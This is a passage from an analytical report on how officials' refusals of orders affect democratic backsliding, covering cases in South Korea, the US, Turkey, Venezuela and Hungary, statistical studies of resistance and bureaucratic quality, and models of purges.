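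Thousands of people gathered outside parliament, and staff barricaded the corridors with furniture. Lawmakers climbed the fences. At about one in the morning, 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it at half past four.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that the assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. In January 2026 the judges who convicted Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, gave a similar explanation and put the citizens first. The following month a court convicted Yoon of insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

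The testimony calls for some caution, because officers who had taken part in an illegal operation had an incentive to describe themselves afterward as reluctant. But the courts could compare their accounts with phone records and hours of video, and the troops' hesitation was visible at the time. The crowd also slowed the soldiers, because removing lawmakers would have meant using force on civilians in front of cameras. If the assembly had been unable to meet for a week, Yoon could have replaced Cho and Kim with officers who would obey.

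### The Adams prosecution, 2025

In Trump's second term, career officials refused some orders but did not stop them. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged New York mayor Eric Adams with bribery and fraud. On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and formerly one of Trump's defence lawyers, told them to ask the court to drop the case. Bove mainly argued that the charges kept Adams from helping with the administration's immigration policy, and he did not dispute the evidence.

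Danielle Sassoon, a career prosecutor whom the administration had just made acting US attorney in Manhattan, objected in a letter to the attorney general. She said that at a meeting, Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dismissal. The lawyers denied it. Sassoon resigned on February 13, and Bove transferred the case to the Public Integrity Section in Washington, which handles corruption cases. The acting heads of that section and of the Criminal Division above it then resigned, as did three more of the section's lawyers. The next day Hagan Scotten, who had led the case in Manhattan, became the seventh prosecutor to resign.

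Bove called together the section's remaining lawyers and reportedly gave them about an hour to find someone who would sign. They discussed resigning together, but Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, volunteered, by most accounts to protect the others. Bove also signed the motion. Carrying out the order had taken four days, during which seven people resigned. In the terms of this report's first section, Bove had more replacements than the refusers could exhaust.

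Bove could argue that prosecutors work for an executive branch that voters choose, and he told Sassoon that she had no right to put her judgement above that of the department's leaders. The law lets the government ask a court to drop a case, so his order was of doubtful legality but not plainly unlawful. The prosecutors' response was about as restrained as open refusal can be. They refused to sign a motion that they could not defend in good faith, and most of them left their posts, but they did not stop anyone else from filing it.

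The refusal still affected how the case ended. Bove had asked for a dismissal that would allow the department to bring the charges again later, which would have left Adams dependent on the administration's goodwill. Because the government and Adams were on the same side, Judge Dale Ho appointed an outside lawyer to present arguments on the request. Ho could not force the government to prosecute, but in April he dismissed the case permanently, writing that "everything here smacks of a bargain". Sassoon's letter had by then made her account of the meeting public. Ho might have reached the same result without it, but he would have had far less information.

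### The Treasury's payment systems, 2025

In January 2025 David Lebryk, the highest-ranking career official at the Treasury, refused requests from people working with the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. Lebryk oversaw the systems that send out nearly 90 percent of federal payments, including pensions and tax refunds. The team wanted access to those systems and wanted the Treasury to hold back foreign aid payments. Emails that later became public show that Lebryk did not believe the Treasury had legal authority to stop a payment that another agency had approved. The Treasury put him on leave, and he announced his retirement on January 31.

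Scott Bessent, who had become Treasury secretary three days earlier, approved the access. Tom Krause, a software executive who had worked with Musk's team on the request, took over Lebryk's duties. Unlike the undersecretaries of 1920, Lebryk had a superior with indisputable legal authority who could sign in his place. He had no deadline in his favour, and no group of colleagues publicly joined him.

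His departure alerted people outside. It became news the same day, unions sued within a week, and 19 states followed. On February 8 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred political appointees and other outsiders from the systems. Later that month a second judge kept restrictions in place and criticised how hastily the Treasury had granted access. She relaxed them in the spring, after the department showed that it had vetted and trained the staff concerned. The refusal and the lawsuits led to better controls on access but did not prevent it. The administration froze most foreign aid anyway, by telling the agencies that award it to stop.

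### How refusers find out about one another

Before officials can refuse as a group, each must learn that the others would refuse too. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. They controlled the local media, but many of their soldiers owned transistor radios and heard de Gaulle tell them not to cooperate. Soldiers who listened together in barracks knew that the others had heard the same thing. Martin recounts that pilots flew their planes out of Algeria or faked mechanical trouble, and many soldiers stayed in their quarters. The revolt ended in four days. Martin cautions that the conscripts already had little enthusiasm for the war.

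In January 2021, before the White House meeting, Donoghue and a colleague held a joint call with the assistant attorneys general, and those on the call said they would resign if Clark took over. Donoghue could then speak for all of them, and none of them had to guess what the others would do. The group was small, its members knew one another, and they gave up little by promising to resign because all of them were about to leave government anyway.

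Bove needed only one signature, so the lawyers could block him only if all of them refused. Even if each of 20 lawyers has a 90 percent chance of refusing and they decide separately, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will sign. The lawyers could have improved their odds by agreeing to refuse together, but an hour was little time to ask 20 people to give up their careers. Bove's deadline put them under time pressure, whereas in 2021 that pressure had been on the president.

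The first refusals in the Adams case seem to have encouraged others. Sassoon resigned before the five lawyers in Washington did, and her letter explaining her decision was circulating before Scotten resigned. But because the prosecutors left one after another, Bove never faced all of them at once, and each departure removed someone who might have persuaded the next lawyer to hold out.

### Leaving the post to someone worse

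Richardson's advice to Bork raises the question of who will replace an official who refuses an order. If Bork had left too, a White House lawyer might have shut down the Watergate investigation along with Cox's office. Instead, most of Cox's staff stayed and continued their work under Jaworski. This supports the view that one official should sometimes obey a bad order to keep the institution running.

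The same reasoning worked out badly for the Public Integrity Section. Sullivan's signature spared his colleagues that afternoon, but within months departures and transfers had reduced the section from about 30 lawyers to a handful. The reasoning also has a general flaw, because if every official believes a replacement would be worse, they all sign, and the leader never has to find out whether a replacement exists. It is most persuasive when the person who signs can name something specific that staying will protect and has some power to protect it, as Bork arguably did.

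Leaders can also make it attractive to replace officials who refuse. Bork wrote in his memoirs that Nixon promised him the next Supreme Court seat after he dismissed Cox, but Nixon resigned before he could keep the promise. Trump nominated Bove to a federal appeals court, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2025. Clark, whose proposed promotion nearly caused mass resignations at the top of the Justice Department in 2021, returned to government in March 2025 and spent a year as acting head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

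## How often officials' resistance stops an attack on democracy

The refusals in Berlin, Washington and Seoul are famous partly because refusals are unusual. A list of famous refusals cannot show how often officials refuse or how often refusing works, because it leaves out the orders that officials carried out without complaint. A fair count has to start with attacks on democracy and then look for resistance to each one. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025), by the Cornell political scientists Friesen and Riedl, does this for 14 countries. In their data, officials resisted about one attack in 15, and attacks that officials resisted strongly were more likely to fail.

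### A record of 1,170 attacks

Friesen and Riedl chose countries where an elected government had set out to weaken democracy. In Brazil, Ecuador, Guatemala, Malawi, Poland and South Korea, that government had lost power by 2024 or given way to a more moderate successor. In Benin, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Serbia, Tunisia, Turkey and Venezuela, the process was still under way. The United States is not in the data.

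The Democratic Attack and Resistance Events dataset contains 1,170 attacks, collected from news coverage, democracy and human rights reports, and an older dataset of political events. Turkey and Serbia together account for 30 percent of the attacks.

Each attack received two severity scores, both from one to five. Scope is how much of an institution or freedom the attack affected, and magnitude is how far it pushed that institution or freedom from working as it should. The murder of a journalist has the lowest scope and the highest magnitude, while a leader's threat against all the opposition parties has the highest scope and the lowest magnitude.

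They also scored the resistance of nine groups, including officials, courts and protesters, from zero to five. A group that only issued a statement got one, weak action got two or three, and strong action got four or five.

Governments and their allies carried out 70.6 percent of the attacks in full and 18.1 percent in part. The remaining 11.2 percent count as blocked, either because the government changed course or because those responsible later faced full accountability. An attack can therefore count as blocked even if nobody stopped it at the time.

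### Which resistance went with failed attacks

Friesen and Riedl used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay the same. They scored each attack 0 if it fully succeeded, 0.5 if it partly succeeded and 1 if it was blocked, and rescaled resistance to run from 0 to 1. They also accounted for who launched the attack, its target, its severity, and conditions such as the country's wealth and the ruling party's strength in the legislature.

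The coefficient for officials was 0.323, so an attack they resisted with full strength would be expected to score about 0.32 higher than a similar attack they did not resist. The average score in the data is about 0.20, so strong resistance would move a typical attack from mostly succeeding to succeeding about half as well as the government intended. The coefficient was higher for courts (0.524) and lower for legislatures (0.279), domestic civil society groups (0.173) and citizens, mainly protesters (0.088). All five were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce associations this strong.

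These numbers are not probabilities, so a rise of 0.5 could mean that half of the attacks fail outright or that all of them succeed only in part. *Resisting democratic backsliding* (Riedl 2025) describes full resistance by the courts as raising the likelihood of blocking an attack by more than 50 percentage points, which overstates the result.

The researchers repeated the analysis for the 114 most severe attacks, a category meant to cover moments when an institution's independence is at stake. Governments succeeded with these about as often as with the others. Only resistance by courts and by officials was significantly associated with failure. Friesen and Riedl argue that this is because officials often have to carry out such attacks and judges have to protect the law against them.

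This result is the best statistical support for the idea that officials matter most in a crisis, but it probably depends on very few cases. If officials had resisted severe attacks only as often as attacks in general, they would have resisted seven or eight of the 114. The true number is probably higher, since officials were more likely to resist severe attacks, but one or two miscoded events could still change the estimate noticeably. The results for protesters and civil society were not significant, but with so few attacks, these groups may still have had an effect.

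### The ruling party's strength in the legislature

Officials and courts resisted most often when the ruling party lacked a legislative majority, and their resistance was also more effective then. The gain in the table is the estimated rise in an attack's outcome score, in points out of 100, when resistance goes from none to full strength.

| Ruling party's share of the legislature | Attacks | Officials resisted | Courts resisted | Gain, officials | Gain, courts |
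|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 185 | 12% | 27% | 41 | 66 |
| Half to 65% | 515 | 6% | 14% | 36 | 45 |
| Two-thirds or more | 449 | 5% | 5% | 22 | 35 |

Protesters and opposition parties, by contrast, resisted about as often whatever the balance in the legislature. A likely reason is that a ruling party with a large majority can change the law. Officials then lose the legal grounds for refusing and the prospect that legislators will protect them. Friesen and Riedl also found that officials resisted less as backsliding went on, and more in wealthier countries.

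The table allows a rough estimate of how much officials' resistance achieved overall. Officials resisted about 75 attacks to any degree. With a coefficient of 0.323, resisting all 75 at full strength would be equivalent to blocking about 24 attacks outright. Opponents blocked about 237 attacks in total, if each partly successful attack counts as half a blocked one. Officials' resistance would then account for at most about a tenth of the blocking, and the same calculation for courts gives about a third. Officials' resistance can be effective, but it makes little difference overall because it is rare.

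### What counts as resistance by officials

Friesen and Riedl count soldiers who refuse antidemocratic orders as part of the bureaucracy. The officers who did not pass on orders in Seoul in 2024 would count, although the South Korean data end in 2017. Officials were more likely to resist attacks led by the military, police or intelligence services, some of which were coup or assassination plots. Friesen and Riedl do not report separate results for civilians, so the coefficient of 0.323 does not isolate the effect of refusals by civil servants.

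Officials were most likely to respond when the target was the independence of the bureaucracy. They may be less ready to defend a newspaper or an opposition party. The scale starts with public statements, so it covers more than noncompliance.

The dataset also misses a lot of quiet delay, which leaves little trace in published reports. If delay makes a minister drop a plan, the attack may never become public, and the dataset misses a success. It misses a failure when an official quietly refuses and a colleague does the job instead, because nobody appears to have resisted. Officials therefore resist more often than the data suggest, but their success rate could be higher or lower.

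Brazil shows how much a dataset of this kind can miss. This one includes 51 attacks under Bolsonaro, while the Brazilian Climate Observatory counted at least 600 regulatory changes. Many of those changes were not attacks on democracy, but officials and ministers fought over rules like these.

### Whether resistance caused the failures

Even a complete record would leave doubt about cause and effect. Riedl describes resistance as ranging from a statement of disapproval to the full legal reversal of an attack. If the strongest resistance includes reversing an attack, strong resistance and failed attacks go together partly by definition. This problem is greatest for courts, whose rulings can be both the resistance and the outcome. Ratings of officials' resistance could also be biased, since a researcher who knows that an attack failed may rate the opposition to it as stronger.

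Officials may also choose to resist attacks that are already failing, as some in Berlin may have done in 1920. The regression adjusts for the strength of protests and other resistance, but it cannot adjust for what officials privately expected.

The model could also understate officials' influence because it holds the courts' resistance constant. When a judge acts on evidence that officials preserved or made public, the effect is counted as the court's. Danielle Sassoon's letter in the Adams case shows how officials can help a court without stopping anything themselves.

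All 14 countries had governments that were already attacking democracy, so the data also cannot show how often leaders hold back because they expect civil servants to refuse. If such deterrence is common, the most important effect of an independent civil service would not appear in any list of attacks.

### Ministries that lead the attack

Government departments and ministries led 23.1 percent of the attacks, slightly more than legislatures (22.4 percent) or the leaders (22.1 percent). The police, military and intelligence services led another 12 percent. Ministries led attacks more than three times as often as officials resisted them.

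The media were the most frequent target in the data, with 23.3 percent of all attacks. One of the most common patterns was a ministry or agency using regulations against independent media, as the Philippine telecommunications commission did in 2006. Attacks on the press tend to hit one journalist or company at a time, often through an abuse of power. Such an attack may need only a licensing office and an inspector, so few officials have a chance to stop it.

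However, the figure of 23.1 percent combines attacks led by ministers, who are usually politicians, with attacks led by their departments, so it does not show that career officials wanted these attacks. A career official who drafts a media regulation on a minister's orders may do so willingly, out of fear or because they see nothing wrong with the text. The data do show that a capable bureaucracy can serve an antidemocratic government, and that defending it against political control is useful only if its officials object to being used against democracy.

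Attacks led by ministries were easier to block than others, after adjusting for the other factors in the model. Courts were also more likely to resist them. A ministry's regulation normally has to stay within a statute, so a judge can check it against that statute. A law passed by the legislature is harder to challenge on those grounds, and the most severe attacks on institutions tended to come through such laws.

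### Larger datasets

Friesen and Riedl said in 2025 that they were coding another 15 countries. By December, Riedl could draw on 28 cases of backsliding since 2000 and thousands of attacks and responses. The main pattern was still that courts and officials resisted most effectively when the ruling party did not dominate the legislature. But Riedl gave no new estimate for officials, and the figure for courts came from the original paper.

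Riedl also argues that public pressure gives courts, legislatures and agencies "courage and direction", and advises protesters to aim their demands at these institutions. The original results support this for courts, which resisted more when civil society groups were active, often because those groups brought the lawsuits. They do not support it for officials, whose resistance did not increase with that of any other group. Public pressure might still embolden officials in ways the data are too sparse to show.

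The older dataset that Friesen and Riedl built on could allow a test limited to civil servants, because it has a separate category for civil service checks on central power (Democratic Erosion, *DEED ACE Codebook v6 Fall2023*, 2024). Democratic Erosion, the academic project that maintains the dataset, says the latest version covers 22,507 events in 152 countries from 2000 to 2023. But university students compile the events from news sources, so this dataset would also miss most quiet resistance.

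Panzano and Tomini (2026), in *Unity makes strength*, examined whether democracy survived, which matters more than whether a particular attack failed. They studied 69 periods of democratic decline since 2000. Democracy had survived in 43 of them, including some where the decline was still going on. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome.

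The researchers had to group officials with judges as "institutional resistance", partly because most periods contained very few events involving either. Institutional resistance without any other major opposition explained democracy's survival in only two cases. One was Peru from 2016 to 2023, where their example is a court's reversal of the pardon of Alberto Fujimori, a former authoritarian president. In 20 cases, institutional resistance combined with nonviolent protest and either domestic political opposition or foreign pressure. In another 15, democracy survived through the actions of politicians, with little or no institutional resistance.

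Panzano and Tomini counted a defence as successful if the decline had not yet ended democracy, which is a generous standard. When they excluded unfinished declines, the finding about broad coalitions held up best. That finding fits the earlier cases, in which officials' refusals mostly gave strikers, legislators or judges time to act. It does not show whether civil servants were an essential part of those coalitions, because the study counted a court ruling alone as institutional resistance.

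### Merit-based administration and democratic survival

Another group of studies asks whether democracies with professional civil services last longer, rather than examining individual attacks. Cornell and Lapuente (2014), in *Meritocratic administration and democratic stability*, gave a reason to expect that they would. Where many officials owe their careers to the party in power, that party has a lot to lose in an election. The government is tempted to favour its supporters and cling to office by any means, and its opponents may respond with a coup. A government that cannot hand out posts has less to gain from behaving this way.

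Cornell and Lapuente argued that merit hiring protects democracy by lowering the stakes of elections, which does not require any official to refuse an order. They illustrated the argument with Spain and Venezuela. Spain's political system of 1876 to 1936 and Venezuela's of 1958 to 1998 had politicised administrations, while Spain kept a merit-based one when it returned to democracy after 1975. Three cases can show how merit hiring might protect democracy but not how often it does.

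Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, tested the link with data from 1789 to 2015. They measured bureaucratic quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how rigorously and impartially officials apply the law. The scores come from Varieties of Democracy, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. Andersen and Doucette compared these scores with state capacity, measured as the share of a country's territory that the state effectively controls.

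Countries with better bureaucracies when they first became democratic were less likely to see democracy break down later. With all controls included, among them national income and dependence on oil, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale of bureaucratic quality was associated with a yearly risk of breakdown about six percentage points lower. Improvements after the transition had a stronger association, with a rise of one-tenth of the scale linked to a risk nearly two percentage points lower the following year. State capacity had no reliable association with democratic survival. The results held when the researchers left out each region of the world in turn.

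*State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026) summarises a 2025 study that Knutsen wrote with Andersen and Svend-Erik Skaaning. The study measured administrative capacity by merit-based appointments, impartial officials, low corruption, and clear laws that the state enforces predictably. Countries with high administrative capacity had fewer democratic breakdowns led by the government in office, but not significantly fewer caused by outsiders, such as military coups. Coercive capacity, measured by territorial control and military personnel per head, did not protect against either.

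This supports only half of Cornell and Lapuente's argument. A merit-based administration seems to restrain governments, as they expected, but the study found no sign that it makes coups less likely. The pattern is also consistent with officials resisting leaders who expand their power, but none of these studies observed officials refusing anything, and other explanations fit as well. *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown*, which covers 1903 to 2010, proposes that a good bureaucracy eases hardship in a crisis by delivering benefits and services, so fewer people turn against democracy. This could protect democracy even if officials obeyed every order.

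The measures are also broad. A country can score well on impartiality or low corruption without strongly protecting officials from dismissal, so the results cannot show what would happen if a government removed only that protection.

### Which comes first

The relationship could also run the other way, since leaders who attack democracy often attack the civil service too. Rutgers SPAA's *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows* (2026) describes a study of 85 countries between 1996 and 2022 by David Ibáñez and Ricardo Bello-Gómez. The study found that merit hiring and impartiality declined as democracy weakened, and that the largest losses came when mild erosion became more serious, not after democracy had collapsed. A researcher who compares countries shortly before a breakdown may therefore find a civil service that is weak because the country's leader has recently weakened it.

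Andersen and Doucette dealt with this problem by measuring bureaucratic quality in the year a country first became democratic, before any later elected leader could damage it. Their year-by-year results are more vulnerable to the problem, because a one-year delay is too short to rule out a decline that began several years earlier. They also used pre-industrial rules for inheriting land as a stand-in for bureaucratic quality, because a modern leader could not have changed them, and got similar results. But inheritance rules may also have affected how widely people owned land, which could influence democracy independently of bureaucratic quality.

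Some deeper cause might also produce both good administration and stable democracy. The Danish article *Politisering af embedsværket og demokratisk tilbagegang* (Politica, 2026) argues that scholars are too quick to assume this, or to treat a politicised civil service as a mere symptom of a leader's success. It suggests studying individual countries in two steps, first checking whether the type of administration determined how officials responded to the government's attacks, then whether that type had its own historical origins and lasted until the leader's election.

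Brazil meets the second condition, because its exams and tenure were in place long before Bolsonaro took office. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because the officials' early success did not last. Cingolani and Spanghero-Lotta note that researchers have given relatively little attention to whether public administration can contain democratic backsliding. Comparing Brazil with a country where a similar leader inherited a civil service already full of party appointees would show whether even that early success depended on merit hiring and tenure.

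## Dismissing officials for disloyalty

Merit hiring can protect a democracy only while the officials it brought in keep their jobs. A leader who inherits a professional civil service can try to remove the people most likely to refuse an order. A purge is the removal of many officials because the leader doubts their loyalty. Governments in Turkey, Venezuela, Hungary and the United States have each opened a different legal route to mass dismissal this century. Some of the people they dismissed had shown no sign of disloyalty. Judges later ruled against the Hungarian and American dismissals, but their final rulings did not give the officials their jobs back.

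### How a purge changes the odds

To purge officials it considers disloyal, a government first has to identify them. Few officials announce that they would refuse an order, so it has to rely on outward signs, such as a bank account, a union card or a signature on a petition. It also needs a legal basis, which may be an emergency decree, a new statute or an old rule never used on this scale. It then removes people and fills the posts it still needs. The officials who keep their jobs see this and draw conclusions about what could get them dismissed.

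Each of these measures changes a term in the first section's formula, (1 − p^(r+1))^n, where n is the number of steps needed to carry out an order, p is each official's chance of refusing and r is the number of replacements available at each step. Picking out likely refusers lowers p. A quick legal route to dismissal raises r, because a replacement is useful only while the order still matters. Filling posts with supporters also lowers p, as does fear among officials who keep their jobs. Abolishing a post whose holder had to sign the order lowers n.

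Suppose a purge cuts p, the chance that each official refuses, from 0.1 to 0.02, and the leader still cannot replace anyone during a crisis. An order with ten steps then succeeds with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82, compared with 0.35 before the purge. If the leader could also replace one official at each step, the probability would exceed 0.99. Nixon had to find a new signatory in one evening while reporters followed every departure, but a leader who has already purged the department may never need to find one.

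How many people a leader has to dismiss depends on how well the leader can identify the officials who would refuse. Suppose one official in ten would always refuse, the rest never would, and every replacement obeys. To cut the share who would refuse to 2 percent (p = 0.02), a leader who could recognise the refusers would have to dismiss 8 percent of the staff, while one who picked people at random would have to dismiss 80 percent. Real dismissal lists are more accurate than random selection but still include many people who would have obeyed. Even those dismissals can help the leader, because fear makes the remaining officials less likely to refuse, whether or not anyone has identified them as refusers.

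### Turkey: names in an appendix

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government, and the violence killed more than 200 people. President Erdoğan blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, whose movement denied involvement. A state of emergency took effect on July 21 and let the government issue decrees with the force of law.

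Decree 667, issued the next day, told public bodies to dismiss anyone they considered to have a "relation, connection or contact" with groups that the National Security Council had declared a threat. Later decrees dismissed people directly, without individual decisions, by listing their names in an appendix. The Venice Commission (2016), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, noted that the authorities had not officially published their criteria. Its rapporteurs learned that these included payments to Bank Asya, membership of certain trade unions, use of the encrypted messaging app ByLock and having lived in certain student dormitories.

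*Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the government, counts 113,290 dismissals by decree and at least 134,000 in total. The government's own commission gave a figure of 125,678 in July 2020, according to the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2020), so the two sides roughly agree on the scale. The police lost 34,636 employees and the education ministry 34,393.

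The Venice Commission accepted that the coup attempt had threatened Turkish democracy and that the state had to act quickly against people clearly involved. But it thought suspending suspects would have removed the danger just as well and left time for a fair hearing. It took the lists of tens of thousands of names, drawn up within weeks, as a sign that nobody had examined each case properly. This criticism is especially strong for the teachers, who could not have staged a second coup.

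A purge itself depends on officials to carry it out, and the Turkish government's decrees protected those who implemented them from legal liability, including criminal liability. The government said this was meant to reassure officials who had to depart from ordinary rules, such as deadlines for bringing a detainee before a judge. The Venice Commission warned that officials might read the clause as permission to commit crimes, and urged the government to repeal it.

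Dismissed officials had few places to appeal. The Constitutional Court held that it could not review emergency decrees, according to the Human Rights Foundation (2019), and it removed some of its own members over alleged links to Gülen. Under pressure from the Council of Europe, the government set up an appeals commission in January 2017, and the president and his ministers chose five of its seven members. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2018) called the commission a rubber stamp, but by January 2023 it had accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, or about 14 percent.

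The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that criminal convictions based on ByLock and Bank Asya accounts had violated the right to a fair trial. In *Special measures for administrative processing of a possible large influx of applications* (2025), the court announced that it would require special forms from January 2026 to handle a possible flood of cases about the dismissals. In June 2026, nearly ten years after the first dismissal lists, it asked the Turkish government whether it had dismissed 23 officials lawfully and proportionately, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR questions Turkey over post-coup dismissal of civil servants*.

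### Venezuela: strikers and petition signers

In December 2002, eight months after a coup had removed President Hugo Chávez for two days, opposition groups called a national strike to force him out. Managers and technical staff at PDVSA, the state oil company that earned most of the country's export income, joined the strike and shut down much of the industry. The strike collapsed after about two months. PDVSA then dismissed roughly 18,000 people, close to half its workforce, saying they had abandoned their jobs. The dismissals required no new law, and the company published many of the names in newspapers.

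The strikers were trying to bring down an elected president, so the government had a better reason to dismiss them than it would have had to dismiss officials who refused an unlawful order. But a government that dismisses nearly half of a company's staff can do little to examine what each person did. In the first section's example, collective refusal was the only kind a leader could not overcome. The strike shows that a leader with enough time can sometimes overcome it too. Soldiers, retired staff and employees who had stayed at work restored enough production for Chávez to outlast the strikers.

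Chávez's opponents then turned to petitions, and between November 2002 and December 2003 more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three calling for a vote on removing him. Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported the president, put the signers' names on his website, supposedly so that people could check for forged signatures. In October 2003 Chávez said on television that the name of anyone who signed against him would be "registered for history". The third petition forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won. Afterwards, a computer program called Maisanta spread through the public sector. Users could type in a voter's identity card number to see whether that person had signed the third petition.

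In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009) used birth date, sex and voting district to match Maisanta's records to national household surveys from 1997 to 2006, giving a sample of about 146,000 people. Until 2004 the gap in pay and employment between signers and non-signers stayed roughly constant. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.5 percentage points relative to non-signers. The later published version (Hsieh and colleagues, 2011) puts the fall in employment at 1.3 points. Signers also became 1.7 points less likely to work in the public sector, a drop of roughly a tenth, though this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

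The best evidence that the list caused the losses comes from comparing people who signed different petitions. Those who signed the third petition, whose signatures appeared in Maisanta, lost about 9 percent of their earnings. Those who signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss, although Tascón's website had named them too. A general slump among Chávez's educated, mostly better-off opponents would have hurt both groups.

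The household surveys do not record why anyone left a job, so the study cannot determine how many officials the government dismissed because of a signature. Hsieh and colleagues also surveyed 1,248 people in 2008. About a tenth of those who had changed jobs since 2002 said politics was part of the reason.

### Hungary: dismissal without reasons

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. From July 6 of that year, section 8(1) of a new act on government officials let an employer dismiss a civil servant with two months' notice and without giving a reason. This came close to at-will employment, in which an employer can dismiss an employee without proving cause and the employee lacks the usual right of appeal.

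The Constitutional Court struck the section down on February 18, 2011. It held that officials without protection "cannot be expected openly to stand up for their professional and legal position", and that this endangered the impartiality and lawfulness of government decisions. But the court left the section in force until the end of May, so the government could still dismiss whomever it wanted until then, as Harangozó pointed out in *Constitutional Court limits gov't rights to sack civil servants*.

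One official, identified only as K.M.C. in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.M.C. v. Hungary* (2012), had already lost her post in an inspectorate on September 27, 2010. She did not sue in Hungary because she had been given no reason to dispute and saw no chance of winning. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Dismissal without justification violates the Convention*, Hungarian judges could only have applied the act, which made unexplained dismissals lawful. In July 2012 the European court ruled that Hungary had violated her right to a fair trial. It awarded her 6,000 euros in compensation and 3,000 in costs, according to XpatLoop's *Strasbourg Court Has Admonished Hungary For Dismissing Employee Without Reason* (2012).

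Because the rule let managers dismiss officials without giving reasons, the dismissal letters do not show how many officials lost their posts for disloyalty, how many were dismissed to save money, and how many were removed because a supporter wanted the job.

### The United States in 2025

The largest American dismissals of 2025 began with people who were easy to remove. On January 20, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told all agencies to send it lists of their probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two in a post. OPM noted in its memo that agencies could dismiss them without triggering a right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Agencies dismissed more than 25,000 of them, according to AM 920 The Answer's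 *Judge rules Trump administration illegally fired thousands of probationary workers*.

Unions and other groups sued. The administration argued that OPM had only given advice and that each agency had decided for itself. In March Judge William Alsup ordered agencies to take back about 16,000 people, but in April the Supreme Court blocked the order on technical grounds. On September 12 Alsup ruled that OPM had "exceeded its own powers" by directing the dismissals. He did not order reinstatement this time because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule it, many of the employees had found other work, and reorganisation had abolished many of their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). Instead, he ordered agencies to correct personnel files and write to the employees that their performance had not been the cause. Alsup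 also called parts of the government's record "a sham", according to *Judge rules that probationary federal workers were fired illegally* (2025), a statement by AGU, a scientific society that was among the plaintiffs.

The government chose people for these dismissals because of their weak legal position, not their opinions, so the dismissals were not clearly a purge. Other dismissals that year were based on loyalty. On January 27 the acting attorney general dismissed more than a dozen Justice Department employees who had worked on the criminal cases against Trump, writing that he did not trust them to carry out the president's agenda faithfully. Three days earlier Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. Another federal judge found this unlawful in September, but declined to reinstate them because Trump could give notice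 and dismiss them again.

Trump also dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. These are the two bodies that handle complaints from officials punished for refusing unlawful orders, so such officials kept their formal rights but had less chance of enforcing them.

### The officials who remain

An official in Ankara who refused an order in 2017 risked far more than a salary. The Turkish government printed the names of dismissed officials in the official gazette, banned them from public service for life and cancelled many of their passports. Some had to leave public housing within 15 days. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that confidential codes in the social security database also warned private employers against hiring them.

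Vague criteria spread the fear further. An official who can lose a post over a bank account that was legal when he opened it has reason to avoid anything that might later look suspicious. Union membership was one of the signs of disloyalty, which gave Turkish officials a reason to leave unions. In an experiment by Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues, unions made Brazilian officials more willing to object.

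In the United States, Trump ended collective bargaining at a number of agencies on national security grounds. An appeals court threw out an order that had protected the bargaining rights of thousands of federal workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026).

It is much harder to measure how far a purge lowers officials' willingness to refuse. The earlier surveys of Brazilian and American officials gave conflicting results on whether fear of punishment matters, and neither followed an office through a purge. The fall in p from 0.1 to 0.02 used above is an assumption, and a purge might even raise p for a time among colleagues angry at how their friends were treated.

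Frightened officials also stop passing on bad news. A manager who has seen colleagues dismissed for objecting will hesitate to report that a project is failing, even if the project has nothing to do with politics. Dismissals that make officials more obedient therefore leave the leader less informed about problems in the government.

### The trade-off between loyalty and competence

A leader might knowingly prefer less able subordinates. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and ability in autocracies. In the model, a ruler depends on a close adviser, the vizier, whom an enemy may try to recruit for a plot. A vizier who joins benefits if the enemy is strong enough to win and is punished if not. Only an able vizier can tell a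 strong enemy from a weak one, and so knows when betraying the ruler would succeed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy is strong half the time, and that a vizier who joins its plot gains 10 if the enemy is strong and loses 20 if it is weak. A vizier who cannot judge the enemy's strength would lose 5 on average by joining, and so stays loyal. An able vizier joins whenever the enemy is strong, and so betrays the ruler half the time. The two are equally selfish, and the able one is dangerous only because of better judgement. Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak and vulnerable rulers have the most reason to hire mediocre people.

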